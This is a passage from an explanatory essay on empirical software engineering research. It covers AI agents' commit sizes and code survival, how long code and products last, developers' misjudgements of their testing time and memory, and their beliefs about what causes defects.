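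Mean commit size is a poor measure of the difference between agents and people. Claude Code's median commit is nearly three times as large as the human median, but its mean is smaller because the human mean includes more giant commits. In *Agentic Much?*, a random sample of 790 Claude Code commits added a median of 70 lines and a mean of 3,743. The largest commit added 1.6 million lines, which accounts for more than half of that mean, and another random sample could easily have missed it.

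The comparison also changes if we count pull requests, which are proposals to add one or more commits to a project. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that human pull requests contain more commits than agents' pull requests and add and delete more lines. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports little difference in the number of commits, and finds that human pull requests change only negligibly more files. People may divide their work into smaller commits than agents do. In Brindescu and colleagues' survey of 820 developers, 76 percent said they split their changes into separate commits.

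## How long do developers expect code to last, and how long does it last?

Repositories date every change, so they also show how long code lasts. Karoline Klever, a software consultant in Norway, used a short Twitter survey to ask developers how long they expected their code to last. She received 291 answers in about five days and presented them in a talk, *What is the actual life expectancy of your code?* Of the respondents, 62.7 percent believed that the code they were writing would still be in production (in real use) ten years later, and 35.9 percent did not.

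She also asked respondents whether a piece of code they had written ten years earlier was still in production. 62.1 percent said yes, 6.2 percent said no, 11.4 percent did not know, and 20.3 percent had not been programming then. Excluding that last group, 78 percent said yes, though nobody checked any of the answers.

In the previous six months, 64.5 percent of the same people had rewritten a piece of code instead of debugging and fixing it. Klever called this somewhat contradictory in CIO's *Programmers expect their code to live long and prosper*, since developers who rewrite other people's code should expect others to rewrite theirs. But both answers can be true if developers rewrite small parts of a system and leave the rest alone.

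### How long lines last

In *Software evolution* (2021), Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia followed 290 million lines of code in 89 open-source projects. They counted a line as dead when someone deleted it or changed anything in it except the spacing. In the median project, the median lifespan of a line was 2.37 years. It was below 1.54 years in a quarter of the projects and above 4.25 years in another quarter.

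In the median project, about 28 percent of lines were still unchanged when the data ended. If a developer had added one of these lines two years before that date, the researchers knew only that it would last longer than two years. Statisticians call such a lifespan right-censored. Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can handle these incomplete lifespans.

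Spinellis and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier estimate, illustrated here with five invented lines of code. Developers added the lines on different dates, so the lines had reached different ages when the data ended.

| Line | Age when last observed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | Changed |
| B | 2 years | Still unchanged when the data ended |
| C | 3 years | Changed |
| D | 4 years | Changed |
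| E | 6 years | Still unchanged when the data ended |

At each age when a line changes, we take the lines still under observation and work out what share of them got past that age. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated share of all lines that survive:

after 1 year: 4/5 = 0.80

after 3 years: 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.53

after 4 years: 4/5 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.27

Line B counts as one of the five lines at one year, but it is no longer under observation at three years, so only three lines remain. The estimate first falls below one half at four years, so the median lifespan is four years. If we had ignored B and E, or pretended that they changed on the day the data ended, the median would have been three years. Both shortcuts make code look shorter-lived than it is. The Kaplan–Meier estimate avoids this as long as the censored lines would have changed at about the same rate as other lines of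 their age.

A median of 2.37 years makes a ten-year expectation look hopeless, but the risk of change falls steeply as lines get older. Spinellis and colleagues described it with a Weibull curve:

S(*t*) = exp(−*λ* × *t*^*α*)

Here S(*t*) is the share of lines still unchanged at age *t*, *λ* sets the overall pace, and *α* is the shape. If the shape is 1, the same fraction of the remaining lines changes every year. If it is below 1, a line becomes less likely to change the longer it survives. The shape was below 1 in every project, with a median of 0.52. The researchers suggest that this is because new lines have had less testing, and developers may be wary of touching old code that works.

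On a Weibull curve with a median of 2.37 years and a shape of 0.52, about 64 percent of lines are unchanged after one year and 23 percent after ten. With the same median and a constant risk of change, only about 5 percent would be unchanged after ten years. The curve is only an illustration, because it combines two medians taken across projects, and any single project may not follow it. With the same shape but the lower or upper quartile of the projects' medians, the share unchanged after ten years is 16 or 34 percent, respectively.

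So the survey answers and the line lifespans can both be accurate. Klever's question about the past concerned "a piece of code", so a single surviving function would make "true" the right answer. On this curve, a developer who wrote 1,000 lines would still have about 230 of them unchanged ten years later. Even a changed line may do the same job as before, since renaming one variable is enough to end a line's life in these data. The median lifespan rose to 2.93 years when Spinellis and colleagues instead tracked single tokens, which are the names, numbers and symbols that make up a line.

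A program can also stay in use long after most of its original lines have gone. *The half-life of code & the ship of Theseus* (Bernhardsson, 2016) gives the half-life of the code in several well-known projects, meaning the time in which half of it disappears. It was 6.60 years for the operating system Linux, 6.04 for Git and 2.43 for Rails, a toolkit for building websites. A developer who says that "my code" is still running may mean the program, whereas a repository is used to count the surviving lines.

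The line lifespans could also make code look too durable. Spinellis and colleagues chose projects with at least ten years of history and commits in at least 85 percent of weeks, and they warn that their findings do not carry over to the many projects abandoned early. A line in an abandoned project may stay unchanged in its repository forever without anyone running it. To judge whether code will still be in production, we also need to know how long whole products last.

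### How long products last

Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, analysed a public list of 141 products that Microsoft has discontinued or plans to. In *Half-life of Microsoft products is 7 years*, he estimates that half of them were gone seven years after launch. If the risk of being discontinued is the same every year, the share left after ten years is

0.5^(10/7) ≈ 0.37

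or 37 percent, well below the 63 percent of developers who expected their code to last that long. For 63 percent of products to survive ten years at a constant risk, the half-life would have to be about 15 years.

This comparison is fairer than the one with single lines, but the populations still differ. Klever's respondents were people who saw her survey on Twitter, and many may have written internal systems for their employers rather than products for sale. Some probably worked on more than one system. If a developer contributes to two products, each with an independent 37 percent chance of lasting ten years, the chance that at least one lasts that long is about 60 percent.

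The list also contains only products that Microsoft has killed or is about to kill, so it leaves out long-lived products that are still on sale. This is like leaving lines B and E out of the five-line example. Jones accepts that this could make the half-life too short, but argues that it would not if Microsoft always killed about the same percentage of its current products. The list includes hardly any products killed before 2000, so it is probably missing short-lived products from those years, which could make the half-life too long.

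*Half-life of Open source research software projects* (Jones, 2025) collects estimates for other kinds of software. The last column of the table applies a constant risk to each estimate.

| Software | Half-life | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Google products | at least 3 years | at least 10% |
| IBM mainframe applications, up to 1992 | at least 5 years | at least 25% |
| Microsoft products | at least 7 years | at least 37% |
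| Research software: code for one publication | just over 2 years | about 4% |
| Research software: tools for one field | about 4.5 years | about 21% |
| Research software: shared infrastructure | about 6 years | about 31% |

The research figures come from a study of 14,418 scientific programs, which counted a program as abandoned after six months without a change to its code. That is a harsh test, because scientists can use a finished program for years without changing it. The three commercial estimates are minimums, as explained above. Even so, for 63 percent of the software to last ten years, the true half-lives would have to be at least twice as long as most of these estimates. If Klever's respondents were talking about typical products, they probably overestimated how long the software would last.

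### Why developers may see mostly the survivors

Jones reports that developers and managers are at first surprised or sceptical when he tells them that the average application has a half-life of four to eight years, and that they start to push back when he cites data. He does not say how many people he has talked to, so this evidence is anecdotal. His claim that developers believe in a future "where software never dies" also fits poorly with Klever's results, in which more than a third of respondents did not expect their current code to last even ten years.

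One explanation he offers is survivorship. Short-lived applications are not around long enough for many developers to work on them, so most developers spend most of their time on applications that last. Suppose a company launches ten products every January, and nine last one year while one lasts twenty. After twenty years, it has 9 short-lived and 20 long-lived products running at any time. Long-lived products are 10 percent of its launches but 69 percent of its running products. If its developers are spread evenly across the running products, most of them work on long-lived code. They would be right to expect this code to last, as long as they didn't assume the same of most new products.

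Some readers of Jones (2020), *Source code has a brief and lonely existence*, raised similar objections. One, with 40 years in corporate IT, wrote that code there lasts for decades because businesses have little tolerance for changing the software they run on. Another doubted that Google, which is known for dropping products, represents the industry. Jones agreed that the available data are biased, but replied that he knew of many banking systems that had lasted only a year or two or had never gone live. Software may last much longer in some sectors than in others, in which case Jones and his critics could both be right about the systems they had seen.

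Klever's results also suggest that experience affects how long developers expect code to last. Among respondents who said they had ten-year-old code in production, 68.9 percent expected their current code to last another ten years, compared with 53.2 percent of the rest. The first group may have been anchoring on their earlier code, or they may have worked for organisations that keep software for a long time, which would make their higher expectations reasonable. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it did not track anyone's code over time.

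Developers also get little feedback on how long their code lasts. In 81 of the 89 projects that Spinellis and colleagues studied, the lines that authors removed themselves had a shorter median life than those that others removed. Authors therefore tend to see their code change while it is young, but someone else more often removes their older code, and by then the author may have left the project.

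Jones also suggests that developers dislike the thought of their work disappearing, but he offers no evidence to distinguish this explanation from survivorship.

### Does code written by AI last as long?

Some developers expect AI coding agents to produce disposable code that projects merge quickly and soon have to replace. Researchers tested this in 2026 with the same survival methods. They could follow the code for only about a year, so their results don't cover ten-year lifespans, but they do show how much conclusions about code survival can depend on the measure used.

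In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked lines of code in 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. By the end, 75.8 percent of the lines written by agents were unchanged, compared with 65.6 percent of those written by humans. The difference may partly reflect age, because the agents' lines were newer on average and there had been less time to change them. It may also reflect differences in how often projects rewrite code.

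To allow for both, the researchers compared lines of the same age within the same repository and calculated a hazard ratio, the rate at which agents' lines change divided by the rate at which human lines change. A ratio above 1 means agents' lines change sooner. The ratio was 1.11 (95 percent confidence interval 0.85 to 1.45), so the data are consistent with no difference or with a moderate difference in either direction.

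*Will It Survive?* (Rahman and Shihab, 2026) also compared code within repositories. Across 215 repositories, it found a hazard ratio of 0.83, meaning that agents' lines changed later. That figure weights every pull request equally, however many lines it added. Weighting every line equally instead gave a ratio of 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference was no longer statistically significant.

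The share of code that changes depends on whether each line or each pull request gets equal weight. Suppose an agent adds 1,000 lines in one pull request and 10 lines in each of nine others. Developers later change 50 lines from the large pull request and 5 from each small one. They have changed about 9 percent of all the lines (95 of 1,090), but the average share changed per pull request is about 46 percent. The first figure describes the typical line and the second the typical contribution, and someone who asks how long an agent's code lasts could mean either.

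Something very similar happened with Devin, an agent to which developers hand over whole tasks. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measured the code from the earlier study again in many ways. A single pull request contained 41.7 percent of Devin's lines, and developers changed only 4.8 percent of those lines during the study. The table shows the hazard ratios comparing Devin's code with human code from all the repositories together.

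| What counts equally | Hazard ratio | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line | 0.90 | 0.43 to 1.89 |
| Each pull request | 1.19 | 0.91 to 1.55 |
| Each block of neighbouring lines | 1.56 | 1.07 to 2.28 |

Devin's code seems to last slightly longer than human code or to change more than 1.5 times as fast, depending on the row.

Estimates of how long code lasts also depend on how researchers track each line. The simplest method is to check whether the same code is still at the line's original position, say line 40 of a file. If someone inserts a line at the top of the file, everything below moves down, and unchanged lines are counted as changed. In a sample of files, 64.5 percent of human-written lines had changed according to this method, compared with 29.0 percent when lines were followed as they moved. Rahman and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that only 36 percent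 of the changes found by the simple method were real.

Copied and automatically generated files also distorted the results. Projects often store other people's code, or the output of a tool, in their own repositories and replace whole files at a time. Excluding these files lowered the share of human-written lines that changed from 46.5 to 25.0 percent, and most of that difference came from one bundled file. Spinellis and colleagues found a similar problem in HandBrake, a video converter, whose median line lifespan was under an hour, apparently because the project had copied in a large framework. But when they removed the largest 1 percent of commits from every project, their overall median rose only from 2.37 to 2.54 years. Their result is therefore much less sensitive to bulk changes than the comparisons between agents and people.

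Statistical significance depends on whether the analysis treats lines as independent. A developer who reformats a file may change hundreds of lines in one commit, which provides little more evidence than a single change. Rahman and colleagues compared Devin's code with human code across repositories in 22 ways. Devin's code changed significantly sooner in 15 of these comparisons when they treated lines as independent, but in only 3 when they allowed for lines in the same repository changing together. That is no more than they found after shuffling the labels that marked code as Devin's or human.

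Agents' code could last as long as human code and still differ in quality, if people change human code to improve it and agents' code to repair it. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines underwent corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, at a 49 percent higher rate than human lines. They identified these changes mainly with rules about words in commit messages and changed files, and used a language model for unclear cases. Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis on their own data. The hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 when they gave priority to keywords and 1.37 when language models classified the commits. Neither was statistically significant, so it remains uncertain whether agents' code gets bug fixes at a higher rate.

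The results were more consistent for agents that work under closer human supervision, mainly GitHub Copilot. Of 44 versions of the analysis, 24 found that the agents' code lasted significantly longer than human code, 19 found no significant difference and 1 found that it changed sooner. For these agents, there is little support for the belief that their code is disposable. The question is still open for Devin, because only 31 repositories contained both its code and human code. With so few, a comparison within repositories could reliably detect a difference only if one kind of code changed about three times as fast as the other.

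## Do developers know how they spend their time and what they remember of their code?

A repository records when code changed, but not how developers spent the hours between commits or how much of the code they still remember. To study working time, Beller, Gousios and colleagues monitored 416 software engineers for five months (*When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs*, 2015). The engineers installed WatchDog, an add-on for the Eclipse development environment, which is used mainly for Java programming. They had Eclipse open for a total of 24,255 hours on 460 projects.

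When developers registered a project, they estimated how much of their time on it went to testing. Weighted by hours worked, their estimates averaged 48 percent, but WatchDog measured 25 percent.

### How the monitor classified work

WatchDog timed each stretch of reading or typing in a file and stopped the clock when the developer switched files, left Eclipse or did nothing for 16 seconds. A Java file counted as a test if it used a testing framework (a library for writing and running tests) or had "test" in its name or folder path. Every other Java file counted as production code, meaning the program itself. The measured value was:

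testing share = time in test files / (time in test files + time in production files)

The rule for recognising tests is generous, so if anything it should overstate testing time. But it sorts time by file rather than by purpose. If a test fails and the developer spends an hour reading production code to find out why, that hour counts as production, though the developer might reasonably call it testing. For the estimate of 48 percent to be right, just under a third of the time in production files (23 of every 75 hours) would have to be testing in this broader sense, which is conceivable. However, the researchers asked specifically about automated tests written with JUnit, Java's standard testing framework, so respondents should not have included all their debugging.

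WatchDog also didn't record work outside Eclipse, such as planning at a whiteboard. Beller and colleagues assume, but can't show, that this unrecorded work divides in the same way as recorded work. It could explain the whole gap only if there were a lot of it and it were heavily weighted toward testing. An engineer with 100 recorded hours, 25 of them on tests, would need another 44 hours of unrecorded testing, and no unrecorded production work, to bring testing to 48 percent of the total.

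The gap is smaller if every project counts equally. The average overestimate is then 14 percentage points and the average measured share is 23 percent, which implies an average estimate of about 37 percent if both figures cover the same projects. The "half" figure is therefore partly due to the engineers who recorded the most hours, who must have given higher estimates than the rest.

### Did the gap hold in a larger study?

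Beller and colleagues later extended the monitoring to 2,443 engineers, two and a half years and four development environments. They report that estimates averaged 49 percent across projects, while the measured share was 28 percent, so the gap held overall, though not in every environment.

| Environment | Estimated testing share | Measured testing share | Reported error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
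| Eclipse | 44% | 27% | +17 |
| IntelliJ | 36% | 38% | −2 |
| Android Studio | 27% | 51% | −23 |

Users of the fourth environment, Visual Studio, did not take the survey. The comparison covers only 67 projects for IntelliJ and 20 for Android Studio, so the reversal in Android Studio may result from the small sample. The overestimate is well established only for Eclipse users.

The overall estimate of 49 percent is also odd, because it is higher than the estimates for all three environments (44, 36 and 27 percent). It must come from a different set of answers or a different weighting. I would rely more on the 17-point gap for Eclipse than on the claim that developers overestimate testing "nearly twofold".

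IntelliJ users look well calibrated as a group, but most of them were individually inaccurate. Their errors were spread between about −40 and +50 points, with no cluster around zero, and largely cancelled out.

Even the measured share of time spent on tests depends on how the data are combined. Pooling all recorded hours gives only 11 percent, because a few heavy users dominate the total. Taking the same number of sessions from each of 181 active developers gives 26 percent, close to the 28 percent from counting projects equally.

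### Were developers remembering, or repeating a rule?

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a 1975 book on managing software projects, Frederick Brooks put testing at half of development time. Beller and colleagues note that their respondents' estimates closely match this figure. But Brooks was describing whole projects, including work by people other than developers, so he could have been right even if developers spend only a quarter of their time on tests.

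The median estimate in the larger study was exactly 50 percent, which suggests that respondents were repeating a rule they had heard. On another question, they also seem to have described good practice rather than their own habits. They said they used test-driven development, writing each test before the code it checks, in 574 projects. Beller and colleagues found this pattern in only 47 of those projects, although developers may have worked that way outside the recorded sessions.

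The estimates also don't look much like memories of earlier work. In the table above, estimates are lower in the environments where measured testing was higher, the reverse of what we would expect if people remembered roughly how much they tested. But with only three groups, two of them small, that could easily be chance.

The 50 percent may have other explanations. Respondents answered with a slider that started at 50. They had to move it before they could continue, but they could have nudged it slightly or put it back. Fifty percent is also a natural answer for someone who has no idea. The researchers could have separated these explanations by starting the slider at random positions and asking whether respondents knew Brooks's rule. Without those checks, the studies give decent evidence that many estimates were poor, but only weak evidence that Brooks's rule was the reason.

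### How quickly does familiarity with code fade?

Developers' memory of their code is harder to check because no tool records it. In *Do You Remember This Source Code?* (2018), Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues asked open-source developers to choose a file they had worked on and rate how well they still knew it, without looking at it first. The scale ran from 1 to 9, with each step representing 10 percent. The researchers then compared 60 of these ratings with the files' commit histories.

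They used a forgetting formula that goes back to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published his experiments on memory in 1885:

*R* = *e*^(−*t*/*s*)

Here *R* is the share still remembered, *t* is the number of days since the developer last edited the file, and *s* is the memory strength, also in days. A larger *s* means slower forgetting. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = −*t* / ln(*R*)

so a developer who reports 60 percent familiarity after 30 days has a memory strength of 30 / 0.51, or about 59 days.

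The formula does not account for relearning, so the researchers based their main estimate on the 27 developers who had committed to their file on only one day. The median memory strength was 65 days. With that memory strength, a developer remembers 63 percent of a file after 30 days, 50 percent after 45 and 25 percent after 90.

The next table compares the formula with the answers of those 27 developers, using the averages that Krüger and colleagues report for each rating.

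| Reported familiarity | Developers | Average days since last edit | Days according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 9 | 15 |
| 70% | 1 | 10 | 23 |
| 60% | 1 | 25 | 33 |
| 50% | 2 | 58 | 45 |
| 40% | 3 | 52 | 60 |
| 30% | 6 | 71 | 78 |
| 20% | 8 | 147 | 105 |
| 10% | 4 | 206 | 150 |

The formula fits the answers only roughly, even though the memory strength was calculated from them. Reported familiarity fell faster than the formula predicts in the first weeks and more slowly after several months. The scale may explain part of the later difference, since nobody could report less than 10 percent.

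For developers who had returned to a file, the formula's estimate could be far too low. One developer who had committed to a file on 11 different days reported 80 percent familiarity with it 299 days after the last edit, when the formula gives 1 percent. Across all 60 developers, familiarity had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the number of days on which the developer had committed to the file. It also correlated with the share of the file's lines that the developer had been the last to edit (0.55). The correlation with file length was 0.16 and not statistically significant.

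More surprisingly, how closely developers said they tracked other people's changes to their files did not either (0.04). Krüger and colleagues suggest that some respondents counted reading a notification as tracking, while others meant studying the new code.

These results all come from asking developers how familiar they felt with the code, without testing what they knew. A developer who remembers editing a file once, six months ago, may give it a low rating because people expect to forget over that time. The ratings would then depend on how long ago the developer edited the file, even if actual knowledge did not.

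We also learn little from the study about the worst errors, because the researchers excluded 14 of the 78 respondents for being far off about the file's length or the date of their last edit. They asked both questions partly to check that people had the right file in mind. For a 400-line file, they would have kept any answer between 100 and 800 lines. They also dropped answers about files last edited more than a year earlier, where we would expect the most forgetting.

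### What do developers recall correctly?

Krüger and Hebig, in *What Developers (Care to) Recall* (2020), tested how well 17 developers remembered a system each had worked on. They interviewed each developer without letting them look at the code, then checked the answers with the developer against the code and its history. The average score was 80 percent.

Developers did well on questions about structure and purpose. They could usually name the file that acted as the system's main controller, explain what a file was for and say which data it changed. They scored lower, between 55 and 75 percent, on details of single methods (small named blocks of code), such as the inputs a method needs and the type of result it returns. Developers can look these up in seconds, so they have little reason to memorise them.

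Fewer than half of the developers correctly answered the questions about how big a file was and when it had last changed. The 2018 study used the same two facts to screen its respondents, so it may have excluded some people who knew what their code did. A developer's poor guess about a file's length is weak evidence that they don't know the file.

Developers tended to remember what they considered important. The correlation between a question's rated importance and its score was 0.51, and every question that more than half of them considered important scored at least 75 percent. Importance may improve memory, but people may also call something important because they know it. *To Memorize or to Document* surveyed 37 participants and found that developers considered some kinds of knowledge more important to memorise than others, but it did not test what they remembered.

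Krüger and Hebig found no significant relation between the time since a developer's last edit and their score on questions about code. This doesn't necessarily contradict the forgetting curve, which describes how familiar developers feel with a file, because they can feel less familiar with it and still know what it does.

The developers also rated their own knowledge of the system four times during the interview. These ratings did not correlate significantly with their scores, although a sample of 17 could reliably detect only a strong correlation. Eight developers lowered their rating between the start and the end, eight kept it and one raised it. Some said the questions had exposed gaps in their knowledge, and four admitted that they had guessed. By the end, most ratings were below the person's score, but this doesn't prove underconfidence, because a self-rating of 60 percent does not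 mean "I will answer 60 percent of your questions correctly". Still, the results make the familiarity ratings in the 2018 study look less trustworthy as a measure of knowledge.

The score of 80 percent is probably higher than developers in general would get. Eleven of the 17 systems had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and eight had only one active developer, who would have had no trouble naming the owner of a file. The developers also helped mark their own answers. This was reasonable because outsiders often cannot judge what a file is meant to do, but it may have made the marking lenient.

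### What do developers notice about working with AI?

Changes in working habits can be hard to notice as they happen. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from October 2022 to October 2024, which the software company JetBrains supplied from its development environments. The logs covered 400 developers who used the company's AI assistant every month from April 2024 and 400 who never used it. The researchers separately surveyed 62 developers about how AI tools had changed their work.

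| Aspect of work | Survey: increased / no change / decreased | What the logs counted | Monthly trend, AI users | Monthly trend, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 82% / 15% / 3% | Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Code quality | 48% / 42% / 10% | Debugging sessions started | no trend | −0.46 |
| Editing own code | 44% / 50% / 6% | Deletions | +102 | +7.6 |
| Using code from elsewhere | 37% / 44% / 19% | Pastes from outside | +1 | +0.4 |
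| Switching between tasks | 26% / 53% / 21% | Returns to the editor window | +6.4 | −7.6 |

The survey and log results match most closely on productivity, if typing more counts as being more productive. That is a generous assumption, and experiments are needed to test whether developers judge the speed gain correctly. However, 56.5 percent of survey respondents said they spent less time coding, while AI users in the logs typed more and more. Both could be true if people typed faster or if the respondents differed from the people in the logs.

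Sergeyuk and colleagues write that respondents perceived little or no change in editing, in contrast to the clear rise in deletions. I think they understate the agreement between the survey and the logs. Half of the respondents reported no change, but among the rest, nearly seven times as many reported more editing as reported less. The survey and the logs also both suggest a modest increase in the use of code from elsewhere.

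The answers about task switching fit the logs less well. Respondents were almost evenly divided between those who reported switching more and those who reported switching less, while AI users returned to the editor window more often over time. Their monthly returns rose by 6.4 each month, so by the end of two years they were returning about 147 more times a month, or roughly seven more times per working day. Someone could easily miss such a gradual change. However, a developer who glances at a web page and comes back has not necessarily switched tasks.

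Code quality is the hardest to compare. Nearly half of the survey respondents said AI had improved their code, but if fewer debugging sessions mean better code, only the non-users' code improved. Developers may, however, debug less because they are writing easier code or because they look for faults in some other way.

These comparisons can't show that a particular person was wrong, because the survey and the logs cover different people and different tools. Of the 62 survey respondents, 42 used ChatGPT and only 23 used the JetBrains assistant, so many of the "non-users" in the logs may have been using AI in another window. Respondents were also asked what had changed because of AI, whereas the log trends include all changes in a developer's work over two years, some of them from before the JetBrains assistant was in regular use.

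Sergeyuk and colleagues acknowledge that the logs and the survey measure different things. Yet they also attribute the gap between them to basic limits on people's ability to judge their own past behaviour, and expect it to persist with newer AI tools. Their data don't establish that, and to test it, researchers would need to survey the same people whose work they log. They would also need new measures, because the number of characters typed is a poor measure of how much work gets done when a developer hands whole tasks to an agent. The assistants in this study mostly completed code and answered questions in a chat window, so developers still typed much of the code themselves.

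## Do developers know what causes defects in their own projects?

Activity logs show what developers type and run, but no log records why a piece of code turned out faulty. Devanbu and colleagues therefore had to compare many files to check one of the sixteen beliefs in their Microsoft survey.

They emailed about 2,500 developers, testers, program managers and supervisors, and 564 (roughly 22 percent) replied. The table shows the four claims that divided respondents most and the four that divided them least, measured by the variance of their ratings. A score of 3 is neutral. The last column summarises the researchers' view of the evidence in 2016. Asserts are checks inside a program that report an error when an assumption is false, and static analysis tools search code for faults without running it.

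| Claim | Average score | Variance | Evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of defects depends on the programming language | 3.17 | 1.16 | Limited |
| Fixing defects is riskier than adding features | 2.63 | 1.08 | Fairly strong evidence that fixes are risky |
| Geographically spread teams write equally good code | 2.86 | 1.07 | Mostly supportive at Microsoft |
| Experience in the project matters more than general experience | 3.50 | 1.06 | Strong support |
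| Asserts reduce defects | 3.78 | 0.89 | Little research |
| Static analysis tools reduce the defects that users find | 3.77 | 0.87 | Mixed |
| Coding standards improve quality | 4.18 | 0.79 | One case study, little benefit |
| Code reviews improve quality | 4.48 | 0.64 | Strong support since the 1970s |

Respondents' agreement matched the evidence best on code reviews, in which colleagues check a change for problems. They favored coding standards, shared rules for how code should look, almost as strongly, although the researchers found only one published test of them. The comments suggest this is because many respondents valued standards for making code easier to read and maintain, which standards could do even if they prevent no defects.

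Of the sixteen claims in the survey, respondents gave the lowest score to the claim that fixing defects is riskier than adding features, although earlier studies had found fixes to be quite risky. Respondents who disagreed with the claim argued that fixes are small and local. Respondents were not told whether to compare risk per commit or per line, which can reverse the answer. Suppose a new feature changes 200 lines and causes a defect one time in five, while a fix changes 5 lines and causes a defect one time in ten. The fix is half as risky per commit but 20 times as risky per line.

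### Do teams in several places write worse code?

Devanbu and colleagues looked more closely at the claim that geographically spread teams write equally good code, because members of two large projects had responded to it differently. Members of project A, the operating system with 400,000 files, tended to reject the claim, while members of project B, a web service with about as many files and developers, tended to accept it. Each project's developers worked in more than 100 buildings and about a dozen countries.

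If both groups were right about their own projects, distance between developers should have been associated with more defects in project A but not in project B. To test this, the researchers collected file histories from 2012 onward and counted each file's bug-fix commits. They also recorded whether at least three quarters of a file's commits came from one building, one city, one region or one country. In project A, 56 percent of files met this threshold for a building and 90 percent for a city. In project B, the figures were 76 and 80 percent.

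A file that people in several cities work on probably also has more changes and more authors, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore used linear regression, which estimates how much each of several factors adds to a total:

bug fixes = *a* + *b*₁ × size + *b*₂ × commits + *b*₃ × developers + *b*₄ × top share + *c* × local

Here "top share" is the percentage of commits by the file's most active developer, and "local" is 1 if most of the commits came from one place and 0 otherwise. Size, commits, developers and top share are the controls. *c* estimates how many more or fewer bug fixes a local file has than a non-local file with the same control values. The researchers fitted the formula eight times, once for each type of place in each project.

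The controls behaved as expected. Files with more lines, commits or developers had more bug fixes, and files with a dominant developer had fewer. Together the controls explained 65 percent of the variation in bug fixes in project A and 34 percent in project B. To measure how much location added, the researchers used Cohen's *f*²:

*f*² = (*R*²₂ − *R*²₁) / (1 − *R*²₂)

where *R*²₁ is the share of variation that the controls explain alone, and *R*²₂ is the share that they explain together with location. By convention, even a "small" effect has an *f*² of at least 0.02.

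| Most commits from one | Project A: bug fixes (*f*²) | Project B: bug fixes (*f*²) |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Fewer (0.0015) | Fewer (0.0035) |
| City | More (below 0.001) | Fewer (below 0.001) |
| Region | More (0.0030) | More (0.0017) |
| Country | More (below 0.001) | More (0.001) |

The largest effect, 0.0035, means that location raised the explained share in project B only from 34 percent to about 34.2 percent. All eight effects were statistically significant, but with hundreds of thousands of files, even a trivial difference will be significant. The effects also went in different directions. Files from one building had slightly fewer bug fixes, while files from one region or one country had slightly more.

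The researchers conclude that project B's members held a belief consistent with their project's data and project A's members did not. They suggest that project A's members may have had less experience with distributed work, because the project began near Microsoft's headquarters and stayed less spread out. They did not test this explanation.

Project A's members may still have noticed a real pattern. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) studied Windows Vista, whose developers worked in 59 buildings across Asia, Europe and North America. Components built by distributed teams had about 10 percent more failures in the six months after release, but the difference became negligible once the researchers controlled for the number of developers. Someone watching the failures could have correctly noticed the difference, but it took a statistical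 analysis to show that team size could account for it.

It is also debatable whether the analysis should control for team size. If opening a second office leads more people to change each file, distance causes defects partly through those extra people, and the control hides that part of the effect. If large components need many people, who then happen to work in different places, the control is appropriate. Researchers can't easily tell which is the case from records of finished projects.

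Most of the other evidence also suggests that distance does little harm. In *Distributed Development Considered Harmful?* (2013), Kocaguneli, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the comparison after another team suggested that the choice of files had biased the Vista result. They report that the differences in Office 2010 were significant but too small to concern practitioners. *Who? What? Where?* examined the web browser Firefox, in which over a third of components had major contributions from different continents. It found no more defects in the highly distributed components than in the rest. However, Bird and colleagues cite Ramasubbu and Balan's study of 42 projects, in which more dispersed projects had lower quality, although good quality management greatly reduced the effect.

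The Microsoft comparison has other weaknesses as a test of what developers know. The survey question was about distributed teams in general, so members of project A could have based their answers on bad experiences elsewhere without being wrong about project A. The paper also reports *f*², which reflects how much of the variation in bugs location explains, rather than the number of extra bugs. Location can explain very little simply because nearly all files fall into one group, and 91 percent of project A's files stayed mostly in one region. Since the researchers checked only one of the sixteen claims, we can't tell how often these developers were wrong about their projects.

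### Where do developers get these beliefs?

Respondents almost always ranked personal experience first among the influences on their strongest opinions. They listed peers 674 times, usually second, and mentors or managers 499 times, usually third. Research papers ranked fifth out of six, below articles in industry magazines and above only "other".

Devanbu and colleagues object that one person's experience covers only a small part of a project. They also worry that one terrible bug fix may convince a developer that fixes are risky, but respondents to their own survey tended to disagree that fixes are riskier than new features. Vivid memories may still distort other beliefs, or new features may cause even more memorable disasters. The researchers didn't ask respondents what they remembered, so their explanation is untested.

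Respondents may also be wrong about where they got an opinion. A developer who hears a rule from a colleague and later notices a few cases that fit it may sincerely credit it to personal experience. *Folklore in Software Engineering* (2026) describes many of the field's beliefs as myths rooted in collective experience. One example is the belief that the vast majority of defects are interface defects, or faults where parts of a program connect. People who work on construction, design and quality seem to take this for granted.

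### Do the files that developers suspect have more bugs?

Shrikanth and Menzies (2020), in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Defect Prediction*, tested ten beliefs, more than the Microsoft team did, but not in the respondents' own projects. They took the beliefs from the practitioner survey they had used in 2019 and checked them against more than 300,000 file changes in 37 open-source projects. For each release, they measured the files developers had changed before it and counted the bug fixes to those files over the next six months. They then calculated rank correlations between the measurements and the bug-fix counts, treating 0.4 as the minimum for any support and 0.6 as strong support.

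| More bugs are expected in | Practitioners who agreed | Median correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a complex history of changes | 76% | 0.46 |
| Files changed by more developers | 64% | 0.50 |
| Files with more added lines | 61% | 0.45 |
| Recently changed files | 58% | 0.44 |
| Commits that add and remove more lines | 57% | 0.71 |
| Files with recent bug fixes | 49% | 0.49 |
| Files with more past bug fixes | 48% | 0.49 |
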